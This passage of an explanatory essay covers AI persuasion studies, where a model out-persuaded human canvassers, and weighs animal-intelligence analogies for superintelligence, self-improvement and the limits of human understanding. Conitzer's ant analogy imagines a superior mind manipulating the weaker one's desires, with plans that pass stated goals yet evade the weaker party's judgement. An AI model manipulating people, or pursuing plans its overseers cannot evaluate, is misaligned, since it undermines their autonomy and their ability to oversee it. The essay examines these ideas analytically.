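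AI also did better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give away money. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Asking people to give a few pence to a good cause hardly tests that prediction.

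The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they were strangers to their listeners, could communicate only in writing, and couldn't paste in prepared answers. A trusted friend, or a good speaker in the same room, might be much more persuasive. The listeners were paid volunteers, and people who refuse to talk to a persuader are harder to persuade.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the listeners again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A machine could talk to the same person every day, which no canvasser has time to do. But nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep adding to the effect or people would stop listening.

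## What do the limits of teaching animals tell us about superintelligence?

Writers have used several animals, including Barak and Edelman's dog, to argue about superintelligence. Ted Chiang argues that because we have failed to make animals cleverer, machines are unlikely to make themselves much cleverer. Some writers compare us with chimpanzees and conclude that a superintelligence would have ideas nobody could teach us, while others also start from chimpanzees but conclude that no such ideas exist.

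### Three arguments from animals

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, Chiang argues that we have little reason to expect an intelligence explosion, because intelligent beings have never made another mind much more intelligent, and an explosion would require them to do something harder still. People who expect one suppose that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to produce someone with an IQ of 350. Chiang replies that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, yet none of them has raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. He adds that nobody has made an animal more intelligent either. Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds an explosion less plausible the more closely he examines the assumptions behind it, which is a weaker claim than that it is impossible.

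The chimpanzee argument starts from the premise that we have ideas, such as how a rocket works, that no lesson could give a chimpanzee. Its second premise is that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. If both premises are true, a superintelligence would have ideas that no lesson could give us. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines a wider gap, with people serving colonies of ants. In one of his stories, the people manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. Conitzer uses an analogy because he can't give a real example of an option that no human could have thought of.

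Defenders of universality accept that we can do things chimpanzees never will, but deny that anything could surpass us in the same way. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood, and that tools can supply extra speed and memory. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, defines a universal mind as one that can eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind can learn. The author says chimpanzees would never build an aircraft, but can't think of anything useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilization never could. On this view, if our ancestors became universal, a superintelligence would only do the same things faster and more efficiently. The author admits this is an intuition without a rigorous definition behind it.

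### Can people make a brain learn better?

Chiang's premise about people has an exception. About one baby in 10,000 is born with phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder in which a substance from ordinary food builds up and damages the brain. Without treatment, these children usually have an IQ below 50. Since the 1950s doctors have prescribed a special diet, and children who start it within weeks of birth usually grow up with an IQ in the normal range. That difference is much bigger than Chiang's 30 points, and it comes from changing the brain's chemistry, not from teaching. But the diet only prevents damage, so it wouldn't raise a healthy child's IQ.

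Improving a healthy brain is harder, though biologists have managed it in animals. In 1999 Joe Tsien's team at Princeton altered mice to make more NR2B, a protein that forms part of the NMDA receptor. This receptor detects when two connected brain cells are active at the same time. The connection between the cells then grows stronger, and most biologists think memories form this way. The altered mice learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. They also remembered objects better after one day and after three days, but not after a week. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports that more NR2B improved memory in rats too.

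Min Zhuo's team reported in 2001 that the change that improved the mice's memory also made them more sensitive to long-lasting pain. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* compared mice with different versions of the receptor and found that stronger connections between neurons improved memory only if the brain could still weaken other connections normally. Some mice whose connections strengthened more easily but weakened less easily had worse memories. The researchers suggest that weakening irrelevant connections removes background noise from a memory.

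Mice also learn better when they live in more interesting cages. In *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function*, Tang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this benefit depends on the same receptor. They found that interesting cages affected the altered mice differently from ordinary mice.

In a more drastic experiment, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, 2013) transplanted human cells into the brains of mice. These cells develop into astrocytes, which support nerve cells and are larger and more complex in people than in mice. The mice learned faster to fear a sound or place linked to a shock, and they did better in a maze. Mice that received mouse cells learned no faster than usual, so the operation wasn't the cause. But ordinary mice can also learn all the tasks tested.

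Selective breeding can enlarge the whole brain, at least in fish. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred one set of guppies for large brains and another for small ones. After two generations, the brains differed by 9 percent relative to body size. Large-brained females were better at learning whether two or four symbols marked the way to food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and about 19 percent fewer young. This fits the theory that a brain uses energy the body needs for other things. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop that theory, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of applying the result to other species.

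The benefit of larger brains also depended on the test. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put a female at the end of a maze, because male guppies don't work hard for food. Large-brained males learned the route faster. By the fifth generation, the difference had grown to 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in the number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task where the correct choice kept switching, and found no link between brain size and the strategies the fish used to learn it. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe had already questioned whether the original experiment showed that larger brains learn better, though Kotrschal's team stood by its interpretation.

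The gene ARHGAP11B, which only humans have, increases the number of cells that produce neurons in the developing brain. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes marmoset fetuses given this gene. Their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, was larger than usual and had folds, which marmosets don't normally have at that age. Scientists studied the fetuses about two thirds of the way through pregnancy, so nobody knows whether the gene would have made the monkeys more intelligent. Mice with the gene have grown up, and *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that they had more neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex and did better on cognitive tests.

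Genes like this probably can't explain most of the growth in primate brains. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives cortical neuron counts of about 1.7 billion for a macaque, 8 billion for a chimpanzee and 16.3 billion for a person. The chimpanzee, which has no human-specific genes, has nearly five times as many as the macaque, while we have only about twice as many as the chimpanzee.

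If quicker learning and better memory count as intelligence, then people have made animals more intelligent, and Chiang was wrong to say that nobody had. But most of his point still holds for brains, because the gains are small and often come with drawbacks. None of these experiments gave an animal a skill that its species had never shown, whereas Washoe and Kanzi gained such skills through teaching alone.

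### Machines as a counterexample

People have had far more success improving artificial learners. On Chollet's original ARC puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent that December, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent. Some of this gain came from practice on similar puzzles, which counts as teaching, but developers also designed new models and let them work on each puzzle for much longer.

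The distillation experiments separate the learner's contribution from the teacher's more clearly. With the same teacher, the largest student model scored 58 points higher than the smallest, which was 1/64 its size. Guppy breeders produced a difference of 15 percent in brain size, and after some six million years of separate evolution, people have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. A parameter isn't equivalent to a neuron, but the comparison suggests how much more freely an engineer can change a learner's size than a breeder can.

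*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* makes a similar reply to Chiang. A person can't attach a second brain to their own, whereas an AI system can use more computing power as it becomes available, and its designers don't need to understand the resulting network for it to work. Another objection is to the size of Chiang's steps, which are 50 IQ points each. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might never produce a pupil with 350, but producing one with 301 seems easier, and fifty such steps would reach 350.

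That works only if the steps don't shrink. If the first step adds 1 point and each later one adds 2 percent less than the one before, fifty steps add about 32 points. With more steps, the total would approach 50 points but never reach it. So whether small steps work depends on the returns to intelligence, which Chiang's examples don't measure.

AI progress has also been uneven across games. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol in about six months. But it also cites Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. If other skills are like chess, a machine might spend a long time within the human range before surpassing us.

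Chiang could accept all of this, because people made these improvements. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, he thinks self-improvement happens in a civilization as a whole, not in individuals. He imagines a program that is as capable as an average programmer and runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares it to a programmer locked in a room for a hundred years with only one assigned task, and few people would expect that programmer to make a breakthrough.

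Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agrees with Chiang about individuals but reaches the opposite conclusion. A scientist has a slow memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Hall argues that if we could build a machine with human-level intelligence, we could build one that works like that whole community. Chiang's programmer would then have thousands of colleagues, all able to read one another's work. Hall's reply seems right, because developers could run many copies, though the copies would still need laboratories.

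When Hall wrote, the practical evidence favoured Chiang's view. Researchers had tried for decades to build programs that kept improving themselves, but all the programs had stalled. The best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, looked for interesting new concepts by modifying the ones they already had, and did well at first. A decade after Hall's paper, AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. *Limits to Learning* warns against expecting the same elsewhere, because a Go program can generate as many games as it needs, while most facts about the world have to be learned by trial and error. Self-improvement has therefore worked best where a machine can produce its own practice material and check the results.

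### How much of human intelligence is culture?

Hall observes that chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. He suspects that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold. His evidence is that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having nearly the same genes. When he wrote, only about 100,000 chimpanzees were left, and humans had that many babies every eight hours. But humans pass on their inventions and chimpanzees pass on very few, so we can't infer from this evidence how much individual brains differ.

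*Limits to Learning* argues that they hardly differ. It draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who explains human achievements mainly by culture, the knowledge that people copy from one another and improve over generations. On this view, we are clever because we copy so readily. Hardly anyone would invent a counting system alone, even though counting to a hundred seems easy. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to hunt or dress for the place. All 129 men on John Franklin's 1845 expedition died there.

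Some evidence supports this account. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, both groups scored about 68 percent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36 percent. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children how to open a transparent puzzle box, including some steps that were visibly pointless. The chimpanzees tended to leave those steps out, while the children copied them. Copying every step is a good way to learn a recipe whose steps nobody can explain, even if it looks foolish with a puzzle box.

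If culture were the whole explanation, however, an ape raised by people should become much more like a person. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son Donald. At first Gua was ahead of him at some things, but she never learned to talk. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald had begun to copy Gua's food bark. Later apes such as Washoe and Kanzi had far more help but still didn't learn a child's grammar. Human brains must therefore differ from those of other apes in some way that lets them absorb a culture, even if two-year-olds aren't much better than chimpanzees at finding a hidden treat.

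This account weakens the chimpanzee argument in one respect. Chimpanzees learn little from us partly because they copy poorly and have no language, whereas people are especially good at learning from others. We already read, ask questions and trust a good teacher, so a superintelligence could add to our culture by teaching us, as other people do. Roman schoolchildren, for example, could presumably have learned to use zero, even though no Roman had invented it.

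But the argument holds whatever put us ahead of other animals. If machines can copy whole skills from one another, as Yudkowsky expects, they could build up a culture faster than we could learn it, even if each machine were no cleverer than we are. A group can also improve through culture without anyone planning it. In many countries average performance on IQ tests rose by about 3 points per decade during much of the twentieth century. Psychologists still argue about how much of this was a rise in intelligence and how much was familiarity with abstract puzzles, but the rise fits Chiang's view of civilization better than his remark that nobody can raise other people's scores.

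### Learnable in principle, but not in a lifetime

Hall says people feel like "slow Turing machines with short tapes". A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and with enough time it can do any computation that any other computer can. Pen and paper lengthen our tape. We can learn about some things we can't imagine. For example, we can't picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians can describe one, predict its properties and get better at both with practice.

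A person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion simple operations to produce each token. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, that would take a person about 4,400 years, and they would finish without learning the information stored in the model. Following someone else's instructions is too weak a test of universality, because a simple machine can do it too. Defenders of universality need the stronger claim that a person could come to understand any idea, and the mathematics of computers doesn't establish that.

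Differences between people are also a problem for the claim. Some people try hard at mathematics or music and seem to reach a limit. Hall suggests that the average mind may fall just below universality, and that the threshold may be nearer the IQ of about 140 that he thinks a research scientist needs. But then the most important gap in the history of intelligence would separate members of the same ordinary families, and defenders would have to explain what changes at that threshold. If the ability increases gradually instead, there is no obvious reason it couldn't increase beyond the level of the cleverest person.

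Even if everyone were universal, learning an idea "eventually" could take longer than a lifetime. Someone who read 50 pages a day for 60 years would read about 1.1 million pages and forget most of them. An idea that required two million pages of preparation would be learnable in principle but out of reach for any individual. *Are Human Brains Universal?* avoids this problem by asking what human civilization could do before the end of the universe. That may be the right question about what we can achieve together, but we learn little from it about what a superintelligence could teach one person.

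Its author also concedes that a larger working memory might let a machine use abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. People can store one in a notebook but, as Towell argues, they still have to think about it a few pieces at a time. The gap between such a machine and people still seems smaller to the author than the one between people and chimpanzees. But working piece by piece might take people so long that, in practice, they would be no better off than if they couldn't use the abstraction at all.

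### Proofs that people can check but not follow

People can already trust some mathematical results without understanding them. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They used a computer to show that we can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour that many numbers, so their program used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to about a trillion cases.

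The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. At 240 words a minute, reading that much text would take more than 250,000 years. Another program can still check every step, and a person can understand how the checker works and why its result is reliable. But the proof gives no reason why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. There may be no such reason, in which case a superintelligence would have nothing more to explain.

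With effort, people have made other computer proofs easier to understand. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the rules of logic that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. The proof was short enough to check by hand but hard to understand, so the mathematician Louis Kauffman rewrote it in a different notation that people could follow. A superintelligence that wanted to teach us could translate its own proofs this way, and would probably do it better.

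People also write proofs that are too long to follow. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians decades and runs to more than 10,000 pages. Hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Other mathematicians rely on the result because they trust the experts, much as they rely on Heule's program because they trust the checker.

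Chimpanzees can't check our arithmetic, let alone build something that checks it, but people can state a question precisely and verify an answer that none of them could have found. A superintelligence's mathematics therefore wouldn't be as closed to us as ours is to chimpanzees.

But checking works only if we understand the question. In another of Conitzer's stories, ants make people enjoy killing anteaters, so the people start farming anteaters to kill more of them. Counting dead anteaters wouldn't show the ants what had gone wrong, because they have no concept of a farm. Similarly, if a superintelligence's plan depended on a concept we lacked, we might not know whether we wanted the plan, even with a proof that it met our stated goal.

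### How far does the comparison with animals hold?

A trainer can only teach a dog, but developers can replace an artificial learner with a larger or better-designed one, and most of the dramatic progress in AI has depended on doing so. The limits of teaching animals are therefore poor evidence for Chiang's conclusion. A failure to improve AI systems by redesigning them would be much better evidence, but so far redesign has improved them. Machines may still prove worse than people at redesigning machines, or the gains may shrink, but experience with animals isn't evidence about either possibility.

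Animals are a better guide to what a superintelligence could teach us, since our brains would stay as they are. The history of teaching animals suggests that a better teacher can uncover surprising abilities and still reach a point where very different lessons all fail. People probably have such limits too. Because we have language, writing and ways of checking answers, we would most often notice them as a shortage of time or working memory. We might learn a superintelligence's conclusions and simplified versions of its reasons, while the full reasons were too large for any of us to hold in mind. That would be a real gap in our understanding, but no chimpanzee is known to have learned even that much about physics.

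The second premise of the chimpanzee argument is still an assumption. Nobody knows how far a machine can get ahead of us, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it is "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees". Conitzer himself says the comparison with ants fails in several ways, including that ants didn't create us. We would create a superintelligence, probably from a huge record of human thought, so it might share many of our concepts even if it also had others.

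Conitzer also assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are. If a superintelligence could alter them, the mice and guppies would be better evidence than Washoe or Nim. The experiments on those animals suggest that a brain can be made to learn somewhat faster, but that changing one part of it can disrupt another, as it did in the mice that became more sensitive to pain. Biologists made those changes with only a rough understanding of how a brain learns, so their results set a lower limit on how much learning can be improved.
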